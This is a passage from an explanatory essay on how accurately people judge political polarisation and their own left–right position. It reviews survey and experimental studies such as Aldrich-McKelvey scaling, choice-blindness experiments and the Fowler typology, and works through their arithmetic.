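| Measured distance | 3.0 to 3.7 |

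Their explanation is that a quick answer depends on whoever comes to mind first, and extreme people come to mind easily. In two of the studies, the researchers recorded the order in which people placed their tokens and found that people tended to start at the extremes. A man asked about Democrats and abortion might think of a campaigner who opposes every restriction. If he has to give one number, he might say 0. If he has to place 20 tokens, he might put eight at 0, then remember some less committed Democrats and put six at 1, four at 3 and two at 5, for an average of 1.4.

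But the method can't explain all of the exaggeration. People who placed tokens in this experiment still overestimated the distance by at least a point. They came from an online pool of regular survey-takers, whereas the study that found almost no exaggeration used a sample chosen to resemble the country, so who takes part seems to matter too. Paying people for accuracy also made the averages less extreme in some cases but did not change the spread, which suggests that a few people had been exaggerating on purpose or answering carelessly.

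The token method is the better guide to what people believe after some thought. But few people think through 20 Democrats before they say where they stand in an argument. When Maria calls herself a moderate, she is probably comparing herself mainly with whoever comes to mind first, so the single-number answers may be closer to that comparison.

People's beliefs about the other side are also unstable. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, surveyed 9,810 American partisans repeatedly between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. They asked how much the other party's supporters approved of political violence and undemocratic practices. One person's estimates often differed by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next. People may have firmer ideas about their opponents' views on ordinary policies,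 which these questions did not cover. Still, if Maria judges her own position by comparing it with her opponents', she might reach a different conclusion next month even if neither her views nor theirs had changed. Random changes like these should cancel out in a large sample, so they can't explain why people as a group err in one direction.

### News about division

Extreme people may come to mind easily partly because journalists write about them. Levendusky and Malhotra (2016), in *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, examined American newspaper articles that contained the word "polarization" or a variant of it. The share of these articles that were about political division in the United States rose from under half in 2000 to nearly eight in ten in 2012. In a subsample of the news articles, nearly 70% described particular people, such as a voter explaining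 why they supported a candidate.

They then ran an experiment in which 1,587 Americans each read an article describing the electorate as deeply divided, an article describing it as moderate, or an article about a television programme. People who read about division put the typical Democratic and Republican voters about 0.2 points further apart on a seven-point scale than people who read about moderation did. That difference is small, and there would be about a 6% chance of a difference at least that large if the articles had no effect. But each person read only one article, and 39% of those who read about division said they saw such stories often or all the time, compared with 9% of those who read about moderation.

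For *Effects of Over-Time Exposure to Partisan Media and Coverage of Polarization*, Heseltine, von Hohenberg and colleagues (2025) recorded nine months of web browsing by 2,462 people in the United States and 2,120 in Poland, and surveyed them three times. In both countries, perceived polarisation increased with visits to partisan news sites and with reading news about polarisation. News about polarisation had the stronger association, even when it came from centrist outlets. The study was observational, so people who already felt that politics was becoming more divided may have looked for such news.

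The increase was only in how far people thought they were from the other party's supporters. Neither kind of news changed how polarised they thought society was. A reader of such news may therefore feel that the other side is moving away from her without concluding that the country has split. She has no reason to think she has moved, and might well infer that the others have become extreme.

### When one's own side agrees

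The mathematical model in Steiglechner, Smaldino and Merico (2025), in *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization*, offers an explanation that involves neither the news nor any hostility. It assumes that people judge how far away an opinion is by comparing it with the differences they are used to within their own group. For a single issue, the perceived distance between two opinions is

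perceived distance = difference between the opinions / standard deviation of opinions in one's own group

Suppose that members of a party rate their worry about climate change from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1. To a member at 5, someone at 3 seems 2 standard deviations away. If the party's members come to agree more closely and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the same person seems 4 standard deviations away. Neither of them has changed their mind, but the member now sees a more divided society. People in a group with more varied opinions would see the same two people as closer together.

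Steiglechner and colleagues applied a two-issue version of the model to German surveys from 2016/2017, 2021 and 2023, which asked how worried people were about climate change and whether humans were causing it. Measured disagreement grew steadily. Supporters of the Green party became more alike in their views between the first two surveys, so the model implies that they saw a sharp increase in disagreement, while supporters of the liberal FDP saw almost no increase. For the population as a whole, the model implies that perceived disagreement grew faster than real disagreement up to 2021, then stayed nearly stable until 2023 while real disagreement kept growing.

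These are the model's predictions; the Germans were not asked how divided they thought the country was. Steiglechner and colleagues say the framework still needs testing. They suggest asking people how different two political statements seem to them, and checking whether the answers depend on how much opinions vary in their social circles.

The model also assumes that people know roughly how much members of their own group differ. The token studies suggest that Americans don't. If people think their party is less than half as varied as it is, and measure distance against that imagined variety, everyone outside it will seem more than twice as far away as the model predicts from the real figures.

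The same rule also affects a member who disagrees slightly with her own party. As the party becomes more uniform, her disagreement looks larger to the other members and to her. She may begin to call herself a moderate even though only her party has changed.

### Correcting the picture

People who exaggerate the distance between the sides might change their own views if they learned the truth. The political scientist Douglas Ahler tested this in a 2014 experiment. Participants who were told the true average positions of liberal and conservative Americans later gave more moderate opinions of their own than those who were not. This suggests that people who think their side is extreme take slightly more extreme positions themselves, because they judge what is normal partly by where they think their side stands.

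Levendusky and Malhotra's experiment seems to show the opposite. People who read about a divided electorate gave more moderate opinions on issues such as immigration and capital gains tax than people who read about a moderate one, by about 0.14 points on a scale from 1 (most moderate) to 4 (most extreme). The first group also rated the other party's supporters 3.6 degrees colder on a 100-point thermometer. Levendusky and Malhotra argue that most Americans like to think of themselves as moderate and independent, so they shift their opinions away from those of the angry people in the article. In a follow-up experiment, readers of the divided version thought the people it described were less like themselves.

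Levendusky and Malhotra suggest two reasons for the conflict. Ahler's participants had volunteered for political surveys and may have been more interested in politics than most people. They also received figures directly from the researcher, and may have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted. Both results could also be right, because a liberal who sees a figure for the average liberal learns what is normal on their side, while one who reads a story about a furious liberal sees someone they would rather not resemble.

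The second result makes it harder to treat moderate answers as evidence of moderate opinions. If a news story about angry partisans makes people choose milder answers, some of them may be choosing a description of themselves that they like, without having changed their opinions. The experiment can't show whether opinions changed, because it measured them only through the answers.

Most later experiments tried to reduce hostility. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* describes one around the 2022 Brazilian election. Supporters of the two main candidates, Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, learned what percentage of each side wanted to legalise abortion in the first three months of pregnancy (a minority of both). The correction made each group rate the other slightly more likable, by 5 to 7 points.

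But the wider evidence for such corrections is weak. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found little good evidence that the corrections work. They also ran experiments with 2,846 Americans, correcting beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy opinions and support for undemocratic practices. The corrections had no consistent effect on hostility or on support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Because participants' estimates changed so much between surveys, the researchers think many people's corrected beliefs would not last a month. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined results for 77 treatments of many kinds from 25 studies. The average treatment reduced dislike of the other side by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks.

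These weak results concern hostility, and people may dislike their opponents for reasons that have little to do with how far apart their opinions are. Corrections could still change where people think they stand. A Democrat at 3.4 who learns that her party's average is also 3.4 has no new reason to like Republicans more or to change her views on taxes, but she does have a reason to stop calling herself moderate for a Democrat. An experiment could test whether people do this by asking them to compare themselves with their party before and after they see the true figures.

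## How accurately people place themselves on a left–right scale

People can misjudge others' opinions and still describe their own position correctly. To test whether they do, researchers compare people's self-placement with a separate estimate of their position, usually based on where they place well-known politicians or how they answer policy questions. The two methods give conflicting results. Many Americans who call themselves moderate are well to the left or right when researchers use their placements of politicians to estimate their position. Studies based on policy questions often find that Americans are closer to the centre than they say they are.

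### Politicians as landmarks

American surveys often use a seven-point scale on which 1 means "extremely liberal", 4 means "moderate" and 7 means "extremely conservative". People use the scale differently, so the same number can stand for different opinions. Asking people to rate the same politicians can reveal these differences. A far-left activist and a far-right activist would both put Barack Obama to the left of Mitt Romney, his Republican opponent in 2012. But the left-wing activist might call Obama a moderate and Romney an extreme conservative, while the right-wing activist might call Obama an extreme liberal and Romney a moderate.

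John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey published a way to correct for this in 1977. They assumed that people see where politicians really stand but report it in a distorted way:

reported placement = shift + stretch × true position + random error

The shift moves all of a person's placements to the left or right, and the stretch spreads them out or squeezes them together. If people distort their own position in the same way, then, leaving out the random error,

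true own position = (self-placement − shift) / stretch

Suppose Anna rates herself 4, Obama 4 and Romney 7. True positions have no natural units, so we can set Obama at −1 and Romney at +1. Her rating of Obama then gives 4 = shift − stretch, and her rating of Romney gives 7 = shift + stretch. Adding these gives 11 = 2 × shift, so her shift is 5.5 and her stretch is 1.5. Her own position is (4 − 5.5) / 1.5 = −1, the same as Obama's, because she rated both herself and Obama as moderates.

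Two more invented voters also rate themselves 4.

| | Rates self | Rates Obama | Rates Romney | Shift | Stretch | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −1 (beside Obama) |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 (halfway between) |
| Carl | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1 (beside Romney) |

Some people put Romney to the left of Obama, which gives them a negative stretch. If someone rates herself 3, Obama 6 and Romney 2, her shift is 4, her stretch is −2 and her corrected position is +0.5. She chose the liberal side of the scale, but her corrected position is on the conservative side because she seems to have the labels backwards.

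### Less moderate than they say

*Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions* (Hare, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) applies an updated version of this method to a 2012 national American survey in which respondents placed themselves, Obama, Romney and the two main parties. The method estimates the candidates' positions from everybody's answers together, rather than fixing those positions in advance, and gives a range of plausible values for each person.

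Some respondents' comments fit their ratings well. One Republican rated the Republican Party 4 and themselves 7, and complained that the party was "too liberal". A Democrat rated the Democratic Party 6 and themselves 2, and thought the party supported big business as much as the Republicans did. Both were open about their opinions, but they placed their own parties at or beyond the centre.

Democrats and liberals tended to place everyone too far to the right, while Republicans and conservatives tended to place everyone too far to the left. If they distorted their own positions in the same way, both groups understated how far they were from the centre. The tendency was moderate, with a correlation of about −0.4 between how far right a person shifted everyone and how conservative they said they were.

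Hare and colleagues think this happens partly because "moderate" is a flattering word, which people apply to themselves and to the politicians they like. Among Obama voters who rated both themselves and Obama, 31% called both "moderate" or "slightly liberal". Among Romney voters, 21% called both themselves and Romney "moderate" or "slightly conservative". 60% of Romney voters put Obama at the most liberal point on the scale, and 32% of Obama voters put Romney at the most conservative point.

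The correction made the country look considerably more divided. The overlap between two groups is the area that lies under both of their distribution curves, and it ranges from 0 if they have no positions in common to 1 if their distributions are identical. According to Hare and his colleague Keith Poole, writing for Good Authority, the correction reduced the overlap between Democrats and Republicans from 0.45 to 0.28, and between Obama voters and Romney voters from 0.48 to 0.26. If both parties' positions followed bell curves of equal width, a fall from 0.45 to 0.28 would mean that the parties' averages were 2.2 standard deviations apart instead of 1.5. Ordinary Americans were still much less divided than members of Congress, where the overlap between the parties was zero.

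People who called themselves moderate had an average shift of about zero, but their individual shifts varied widely. Many were what Hare and colleagues call "illusory moderates", whose placements of politicians suggest that they belong further left or right. To check this without a scale, the researchers used a 2010 survey that asked whether people supported eight proposals before Congress, such as the Affordable Care Act, and ranked people by the share of their answers that were conservative. Of 1,663 self-described moderates, 34% were far from the middle, in the most liberal or most conservative quarter. Half of all respondents were in those two quarters, so calling oneself moderate was still some evidence of being near the middle.

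The shift also varied with where people lived. On average, people in Vermont, a liberal state, placed politicians further to the right than people in South Dakota did. People who call themselves moderate may therefore mean different things in the two states.

### Doubts about the correction

Bølstad (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Aldrich–McKelvey Scaling*, argues that the version of the method Hare and colleagues used overfits, meaning it treats random noise as information. It estimates a separate shift and stretch for each person, sometimes from as few as four placements, so small errors in those placements can greatly change the person's corrected position. If Anna had rated Obama 3 instead of 4, her corrected position would have been −0.5, halfway back to the centre.

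The problem is worst for people who see little difference between the candidates, because the formula divides by the stretch and can give very large results when the stretch is close to zero. Suppose a man rates himself 6, Obama 4 and Romney 6. His shift is 5, his stretch is 1 and his position is +1, the same as Romney's. If he had rated Romney 5, his stretch would have been 0.5 and his position +3, three times as far from the centre as Romney. For one respondent in the 2012 survey, the plausible positions ran beyond 10,000 in both directions, on a scale where Obama and Romney are about 2 points apart.

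Bølstad's own version assumes that people's shifts and stretches come from a common population, so that one person's odd answers count for less. It also allows for random error in self-placement. In simulations where the true positions were known, it recovered them at least as well as the older version in every scenario, and often better. On the 2012 data, the two versions' estimates of people's positions correlated at only 0.6. The older version sometimes placed people at extreme positions when they had placed themselves exactly at the midpoint. Bølstad's version rarely moved anyone much further from the centre than they had placed themselves, though it estimated a 10–12% chance that any given respondent had the scale backwards.

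This criticism weakens some of the 2014 findings more than others. Hare and colleagues reported that 44% of people were more extreme than Obama or Romney after the correction, and noise could easily inflate that figure. But noise usually blurs two groups together, so it probably didn't cause the fall in overlap. Bølstad's version also reproduced the main pattern, in which people on the left shifted their placements to the right and people on the right shifted theirs to the left. That pattern was not clear in a 1980 survey under either version. Bølstad suggests it may have grown as the electorate became more polarised.

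Another problem remains even with a better statistical model. The method treats every misplacement of Obama as a quirk in how a person uses the scale, but it could be a mistake about Obama. Suppose that Anna's views are in the centre and she wrongly believes that Obama's are too. She has placed herself correctly, but the formula still moves her to −1. Ben's number for Obama could also be a mistake, since people tend to exaggerate how extreme the other side is (false polarisation).

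Americans as a group know roughly where politicians stand. When Hare and colleagues estimated the positions of senators and Senate candidates from the public's ratings, the estimates correlated with voting records at 0.75 among Democrats and 0.69 among Republicans. But averages can be accurate even when many individuals are wrong, and Anna's correction depends on her own beliefs about Obama.

One solution is to have people place something they can't be misinformed about. Gary King and Jonathan Wand developed a correction that uses short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. If everyone reads the same description of an invented party, any difference in where they place it comes from how they use the scale or from careless reading. But according to *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023), King thought in 2004 that the most satisfactory corrections were methods built for a particular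 application, such as Aldrich and McKelvey's older one.

*A Political Spectrograph* reports a test similar to a vignette test. In May 2024, 508 Americans rated political statements on a 100-point slider from liberal to conservative. Each person saw 30 statements from a pool of 68, which covered the range of views people might express online or in person. Liberals, moderates and conservatives gave the statements nearly the same ratings on average. Some participants were also shown the speaker's supposed party ("A Democrat says…"), which made little difference.

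Individuals still disagreed a good deal. Ratings of a single statement had an average standard deviation of about 20 points, more than the 16 points between "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal" on the slider. Differences in how people use the scale therefore seem to be common, but in this sample they were not related to people's politics. That makes it more likely that the pattern in Hare and colleagues' data came from beliefs about politicians.

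This doesn't settle the matter, though. Hare and colleagues suggested that people like to call themselves and their favorite candidates moderate. People have no such motive when they rate a stranger's statement, so someone could read the scale exactly as others do and still rate themselves as more moderate than they are.

### Labels and answers about policy

Researchers can also ask people about policy rather than about politicians. *Who is Left-wing and Who Just Thinks They Are?* (Rockey, 2009) used the World Values Survey, which covers more than 280,000 people in over 80 countries across nearly 30 years. People placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right, and used another ten-point scale to say whether incomes should be more equal or whether larger differences were needed as incentives.

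People's self-placement and their views on inequality had a correlation of only 0.11. Self-placement therefore predicted views on inequality poorly, but this doesn't show that people misplaced themselves. Someone may call themselves right-wing because of religion or immigration instead. The survey also covered dictatorships and former communist countries, where "left" may bring other things to mind. Rockey concluded that the left–right scale has a broadly consistent meaning across countries, because the relationship between the two answers was almost always positive, even if it was weak.

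Men were more right-wing than women on inequality and more likely to call themselves right-wing, so their labels matched their answers, as did richer people's. The groups whose labels did not match their answers are more interesting for self-knowledge. Better-educated people were more likely to call themselves left-wing but were more in favor of income differences. Older people called themselves more right-wing than younger people did, though the two groups' views on inequality hardly differed.

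The result for education held for several other questions. One question described two secretaries of the same age doing the same job, where the faster and more reliable one earns considerably more. Better-educated people were more likely to say this was fair. In a stricter analysis that followed groups of people born in the same decade, better-educated people still clearly preferred income differences, but their tendency to call themselves left-wing was no longer statistically reliable.

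Rockey suggests that educated people may compare themselves with their peers, or may have a different idea of how wide the range of possible views is. If they compare themselves with their peers, they may be placing themselves correctly within a narrower group, like Daniel's colleagues.

Zell and Bernstein (2014), in *You may think you're right*, ran a more detailed test on young Americans. Participants chose one of seven labels for themselves, from "liberal Democrat" through "independent" to "conservative Republican". They then took a 12-question Pew Research Center quiz on issues such as abortion, labor unions and environmental laws, which sorted them into the same seven categories. The table shows the results for 199 students and for 360 online survey participants, whose average age was 28.

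| | Students: own label | Students: quiz result | Online: own label | Online: quiz result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 13% | 39% | 28% | 63% |
| Average or moderate Democrat | 37% | 30% | 31% | 19% |
| Independent | 28% | 15% | 28% | 8% |
| Republican of any kind | 22% | 16% | 13% | 10% |

People's chosen labels correlated with their quiz results at 0.57 among the students and 0.55 online, so they had a fair idea of where they stood relative to one another. But the students placed themselves about 0.7 of a category too far to the right, and the online participants about 0.9. Only about half as many students scored as independent on the quiz as had chosen that label. Online, 28% chose the label and 8% scored as independent.

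Part of the mismatch between people's own labels and their quiz results depends on how the quiz defines the middle. Pew gave each answer a score, weighted it by how strongly the question was related to party loyalty, and set zero at the average registered voter's score. It then put each person in the category whose typical score was closest to theirs. People counted as independents only if they scored between −0.86 and 0.61, and everyone below −3.40 counted as a liberal Democrat. The young people in these studies were more liberal than the average voter, so many of them were classed as liberal Democrats. If they were comparing themselves with other young people, their own labels may have been about right.

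"Independent" is also an odd name for a position. Someone who agrees with Democrats on most issues but dislikes both parties could correctly choose it, and the answer would count as a mistake on the quiz.

Zell and Bernstein found that conservatives underestimated their liberalism more than others did, while people who called themselves liberal Democrats slightly overestimated theirs. They therefore rejected the idea that the error came from young people comparing themselves with their liberal friends, which they reasoned would make everyone underestimate their liberalism by the same amount. They proposed instead that conservatives value group loyalty more and so identify more strongly with the conservative label.

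But random errors would produce much the same pattern. Some people who choose the label furthest to the right have overshot, so the group's average quiz score will be closer to the sample's average, which was well to the left. People who choose the most liberal label can also be wrong in only one direction, because no category lies beyond it. If there is a constant shift on top of these random errors, conservatives will seem badly biased and liberals slightly biased the other way. So the difference between liberals and conservatives isn't strong evidence against comparison with friends.

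In their third study, Zell and Bernstein recruited 22 students for each of the seven labels, 154 in all. Of the 66 self-described Republicans, 19 scored as Democrats on the quiz, while no self-described Democrats scored as Republicans. The labels also helped predict how students had voted in 2012, even after the researchers controlled for quiz scores. They took this as a sign that people's mistaken ideas about themselves influence their votes. But the labels could equally contain information that the 12 questions miss, such as views on taxes or war, in which case the label would be partly right where the quiz was wrong.

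A British study found even larger gaps. *UK's political center ground could be further to the left than thought* (2016) describes a survey of strong supporters of six parties, which researchers at the University of Sussex and Queen Mary University of London conducted after the 2015 general election. The supporters placed themselves on a scale from 0 (very left-wing) to 10 (very right-wing) and answered questions about their political attitudes. Conservatives placed themselves at 7.53 on average, but their answers put them at 5.08. Supporters of UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union, placed themselves at 6.77, but their answers put them at 2.62.

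Paul Webb, one of the researchers, warned that the questions measured only economic opinions well. A UKIP supporter who wants more public spending and much less immigration would look left-wing on such a measure. She might reasonably call herself right-wing because immigration matters most to her.

These supporters mostly placed themselves closer to the centre than they placed their parties. UKIP supporters put their party at 7.28, half a point to the right of themselves, and Conservative supporters put theirs at 7.82. Labour supporters were the clear exception. They placed themselves well to the left of their party, shortly before it elected the left-winger Jeremy Corbyn as leader.

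### More moderate than they say

The sample that rated the 68 statements also provides a test of self-placement. Participants rated themselves on the 100-point slider, from −50 (liberal) to 50 (conservative). Then they said how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Wealth inequality is a big problem" and "Abortion should be restricted by the government". The researchers reversed the scores for liberal statements and averaged all ten. The averages followed the labels fairly well, since the labels accounted for about 61% of the variation in them. But they were much more central. The line that best fits the data is

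average policy answer = 0.52 × self-placement − 8

Someone who calls herself very conservative (32) would have an average answer of about 9, closer to the centre than "somewhat conservative". Someone who calls himself very liberal (−32) would average about −25. People who put themselves at exactly zero would average −8, slightly on the liberal side.

This is the reverse of what Hare and colleagues found. It would mean that people exaggerate how far from the centre they are, and that some self-described conservatives are moderates.

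However, as with Broockman's respondents, strong opinions on opposite sides of the scale can produce an average near the middle. Someone who gives four answers at 40, four at 20 and two at −30 averages only 18.

The wording of the statements also matters. Most participants, including many conservatives, agreed that regulations on corporations are generally good. Yet when the same people placed themselves from liberal to conservative on the issue of corporate regulation, their answers closely followed their general labels. A conservative who thinks regulation is generally good, but wants less of it than liberals do, could give both answers without contradiction, because the scale measures her position relative to other people and the statement only measures whether she approves of regulation at all.

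People may also associate the labels with more than a set of policies. *A Political Spectrograph* describes work by Yeung and Quek, who found that few Americans know the textbook definitions of "liberal" and "conservative". When Yeung and Quek replaced the two words with descriptions, such as support for social change and active government or support for traditional values and limited government, people placed themselves closer to the middle. The labels seem to lead people to place themselves further from the middle, perhaps because they also name political teams.

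*How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology* (Borelli, 2026) reports a Pew survey from April 2026 in which 5,103 American adults rated themselves and both parties on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). The survey offers another check on whether people generally like to look moderate. If most do, most Democrats should place themselves to the right of their party and most Republicans to the left of theirs.

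| | Further from the centre than their party | Same as their party | Closer to the centre, or on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 39% to its left | 23% | 36% to its right |
| Republicans | 38% to its right | 26% | 36% to its left |

The two directions are almost equally common. (The groups include independents who lean towards each party, and the headings assume that people saw the Democratic Party as left of centre and the Republican Party as right of centre, as most did.) 25% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose 5, the midpoint, so self-described moderates are not rare, but people don't generally claim to be more moderate than their own side. The survey had no separate measure of people's opinions, so it can't show whether the 36% and the 39% were right about themselves.

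The British supporters' tendency to place themselves nearer the centre than their parties is hard to reconcile with this. They were the most committed supporters, about 15% of the electorate, whereas the Pew figures cover everyone who identifies with or leans towards a party. Strong supporters may have more reason to reassure a researcher that they aren't fanatics, or British and American parties may differ in how far they stand from their voters.

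### Why the methods disagree

Each method requires a centre and a unit for measuring distance from it, and these differ between studies.

| | What the researchers compared with self-placement | Where they put the centre | How people compared with their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare and colleagues | Ratings of politicians | Roughly halfway between the two sides' politicians | Often further from the centre |
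| Zell and Bernstein | 12 policy questions | The average registered voter | Further to the left |
| British party supporters | Questions mainly about economics | The midpoint of the scoring scale | Much further to the left |
| *A Political Spectrograph* | Ten policy statements | Neither agreeing nor disagreeing, on average | Closer to the centre, and slightly to the left |

In the British figures, how moderate someone looks depends heavily on the choice of centre. If the median voter scores 3.5 on those questions, because many of the left-wing positions are popular, then a Conservative who scores 5.08 is well to the right of most voters, as she said. Her score looks moderate only because it is near the midpoint of 5, and what any midpoint represents depends on the questions the researchers asked.

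The unit of distance can change the result even within one survey. In the Pew data, the public as a whole put the Democratic Party at 2.8 and the Republican Party at 7.2 on average. If the parties are set at −1 and +1, Democrats' average self-placement of 3.6 becomes −0.64, and Republicans' average of 7.1 becomes +0.95. By this measure, the average supporter of each party is somewhat more moderate than the party.

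Aldrich and McKelvey's formula measures each group by its own ratings of the parties. Democrats put their party at 3.8 and the Republicans at 7.7, so their shift is 5.75, their stretch is 1.95 and their position is −1.10. Republicans put the Democrats at 1.8 and their own party at 6.9, so their shift is 4.35, their stretch is 2.55 and their position is +1.08. With this formula, both groups stand slightly further out than their parties, and the distance between them is 2.2 instead of 1.6.

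This is only a sketch, because the real method works with individuals, and averages may behave differently. The two calculations use the same answers and differ only in what they assume about why Democrats put the Republican Party at 7.7 when Republicans put it at 6.9. The corrected distance is better if Democrats see the party accurately but use the scale differently, and the uncorrected distance is better if they use the scale as Republicans do but are mistaken about the party. The shared ratings of political statements favor the second explanation, though probably not for everyone.

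The studies agree more about people's order on the scale. Someone who calls herself conservative usually gives more conservative answers than someone who calls herself liberal, and the relationship is fairly strong in American samples. People therefore seem to know which side of others they are on better than they know how far they are from others or from the middle. This is a problem for Maria, because "I'm a moderate" is a claim about distance from the middle.

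### Reasons for a moderate score

All these comparisons assume that people who place themselves on the scale are reporting something they know about themselves. But in the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues described earlier, people accepted neutral ratings that someone else had supplied, so self-placements may be partly made up on the spot.

In the first experiment, the researchers approached people in New York in the week of the first presidential debate of 2016 and analysed answers from 122 of them. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "diplomatic" and "experienced", by marking a line for each trait with one candidate at each end. An experimenter watched 69 of them fill in the form and secretly made a copy with the most extreme marks moved towards the middle. The experimenter then pasted the copy over the original and asked participants to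 explain some of the answers.

On average, the experimenters moved between eight and nine of the 12 marks. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers that they discussed, and none of them said they suspected a trick. The 12% may overstate how often people noticed, because in a similar Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people also corrected about 7% of unaltered answers.

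Next, the experimenter and the participant counted how many answers favored each candidate and how many fell in the middle 30% of the line, labeled "open-minded" on the form. Only a quarter of these participants had originally given mostly open-minded answers. After the alterations, 97% appeared to have done so. When asked to explain their supposed open-mindedness, 94% of them gave reasons. One who had favored Clinton said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate." A strong supporter of Trump said he saw both candidates as "in the middle" and didn't really stand for either of them.

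Some participants may have accepted the label "open-minded" because it is at least as flattering as "moderate". They may also have been polite, or reluctant to argue with a researcher holding what looked like their own form. Most were students and nearly all planned to vote for Clinton, so the researchers repeated the experiment online with supporters of both candidates. Petter Johansson, who led the research, said in a statement from Lund University that political attitudes are "highly malleable and context-sensitive".

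The participants' opinions of the candidates seem to have been harder to change than their descriptions of themselves. At the end of the New York experiment, everyone rated how competent Clinton and Trump were as leaders. The average gap between the two ratings was 53 points among people with altered forms and 48 among people with unaltered forms, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who had just explained why they were open-minded were as divided about the candidates as everyone else. False answers can have more effect on policy questions. In an earlier study, Strandberg and others found that people who accepted altered answers moved their attitudes in that direction, and the change lasted at least a week.

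In the New York study, being able to explain a moderate score was almost no evidence that the score was right. Of the people who saw their real scores, 90% could justify them, and so could 94% of those who saw false ones. A self-described moderate can probably give a reason for her position, perhaps a good one, but she may still be wrong about where she stands.

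## What people who call themselves moderate believe

In 2025, 33% of American adults called their political views moderate, 35% conservative and 28% liberal, according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, which draws on more than 13,000 interviews. The moderate share was 43% in 1992 and has fallen while the liberal share has grown, mainly among Democrats.

The share of people who call themselves moderate depends on which other answers a survey offers. Fowler and colleagues note that only 23% of respondents to the 2020 American National Election Study chose "moderate or middle of the road", while 17% said they hadn't thought much about it. That survey also offered "slightly liberal" and "slightly conservative". Some of the people who told Gallup they were moderate would probably have picked one of those answers if they could.

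People who call themselves moderate could have views that are near the median, at the midpoint, mixed or mild. Their answers to policy questions should help show which, but political scientists disagree about how to interpret those answers.

### Sorting people by their answers

Many Americans give some liberal answers and some conservative ones. Fowler and colleagues' statistical model allows for three types of people. One-dimensional people have views that fit a single line from liberal to conservative, wherever on the line they stand. Idiosyncratic people have real views that don't fit the line. Inattentive people answer as if at random.

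The model can separate these types because some conservative positions are more popular than others. In surveys from 2016 to 2018, 75% of people gave the conservative answer on a "buy and hire American" policy, 50% on repealing the Affordable Care Act (Obama's health insurance law) and 18% on making abortion illegal. If someone's views fit the line and they hold the rarest of these positions, they should also hold the other two. Mixed answers therefore fit the line if a person backs only "buy American", but not if they back only making abortion illegal.

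Real answers are less tidy, so the model works with probabilities. For a one-dimensional person,

probability of a conservative answer = Λ(β(x − α))

Here x is the person's position on the line, α is the position at which both answers are equally likely, and β measures how sharply the question divides left from right. The function Λ turns any number into a probability. For an idiosyncratic person, the probability is λ, which varies by question but is the same for everyone of that type. For an inattentive person, it is always 1/2.

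Suppose Ruth and Tom both want to ban late-term abortion, raise the minimum wage and stay in the Paris climate agreement, but only Ruth wants to make all abortion illegal. The table shows how often people of each type gave the conservative answer, with one-dimensional people divided into thirds.

| | Conservative third | Middle third | Liberal third | Idiosyncratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban late-term abortion | 89% | 63% | 31% | 85% |
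| Make abortion illegal | 27% | 7% | 2% | 35% |
| Don't raise the minimum wage | 74% | 20% | 4% | 19% |
| Leave the Paris agreement | 97% | 29% | 1% | 35% |

An idiosyncratic person would give Ruth's four answers with probability 0.85 × 0.35 × 0.81 × 0.65, or about 0.157. The same calculation gives an average of 0.011 for the three one-dimensional groups and 0.063 for an inattentive person. After weighting by how common each type is, Ruth has a 73% chance of being idiosyncratic and an 18% chance of being one-dimensional. Tom, who gave one different answer, has a 70% chance of being one-dimensional. Four questions are too few to classify someone reliably, and Fowler and colleagues required at least 20 per person. With that many, the model assigned 74% of respondents to one type with a probability above 90%.

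Across all their surveys, they estimated that 73% of Americans were one-dimensional, 21% idiosyncratic and 6.5% inattentive. The idiosyncratic share ranged from 13.5% in the 2017 survey to 32% in the 2015 one.

The 73% of people who are one-dimensional include committed liberals and conservatives as well as centrists. Fowler and colleagues used "moderate" for the middle third of this group, which is 24% of everyone. If they had used the middle fifth, the share would have been 15%. A more informative result is that people whose answers put them near the centre overall had, in most cases, a little over a one-half chance of being one-dimensional and a little under a one-half chance of being idiosyncratic. The one-dimensional ones were more likely to call themselves moderate than others with similar scores.

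The middle third do not hold middling views on everything. In the surveys from 2016 to 2018, 93% of them backed "buy and hire American" and 80% wanted a higher minimum wage, but they split almost evenly on repealing the Affordable Care Act. They are more like the median person than like someone who always picks the midpoint.

### A line and a point

Broockman and Lauderdale argue that this model classifies far too many people as one-dimensional because of its geometry. On a map where east is more conservative about economics and north is more conservative about social issues, consistent liberals are in the south-west and consistent conservatives are in the north-east. The model therefore draws its line between those two corners. It represents all idiosyncratic people with a single point, because λ is the same for all of them. It then, in effect, assigns each person to the line or the point,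 whichever is nearer.

Two opposite corners of the map are far from the line. People in the north-west are liberal on economics and conservative on social issues, and libertarians, in the south-east, are the reverse. The point can be in only one of these corners. If it is in the north-west, libertarians are closer to the line than to the point, so they count as one-dimensional. The part of the line nearest them is its middle, so they also count as moderates, though they may have strong views on both subjects.

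Broockman and Lauderdale produced this result with 2,500 simulated voters, then drew similar maps from the surveys that Fowler and colleagues had used. In almost every year, the idiosyncratic group filled one of the two corners, and the model classified most people in the opposite corner as one-dimensional.

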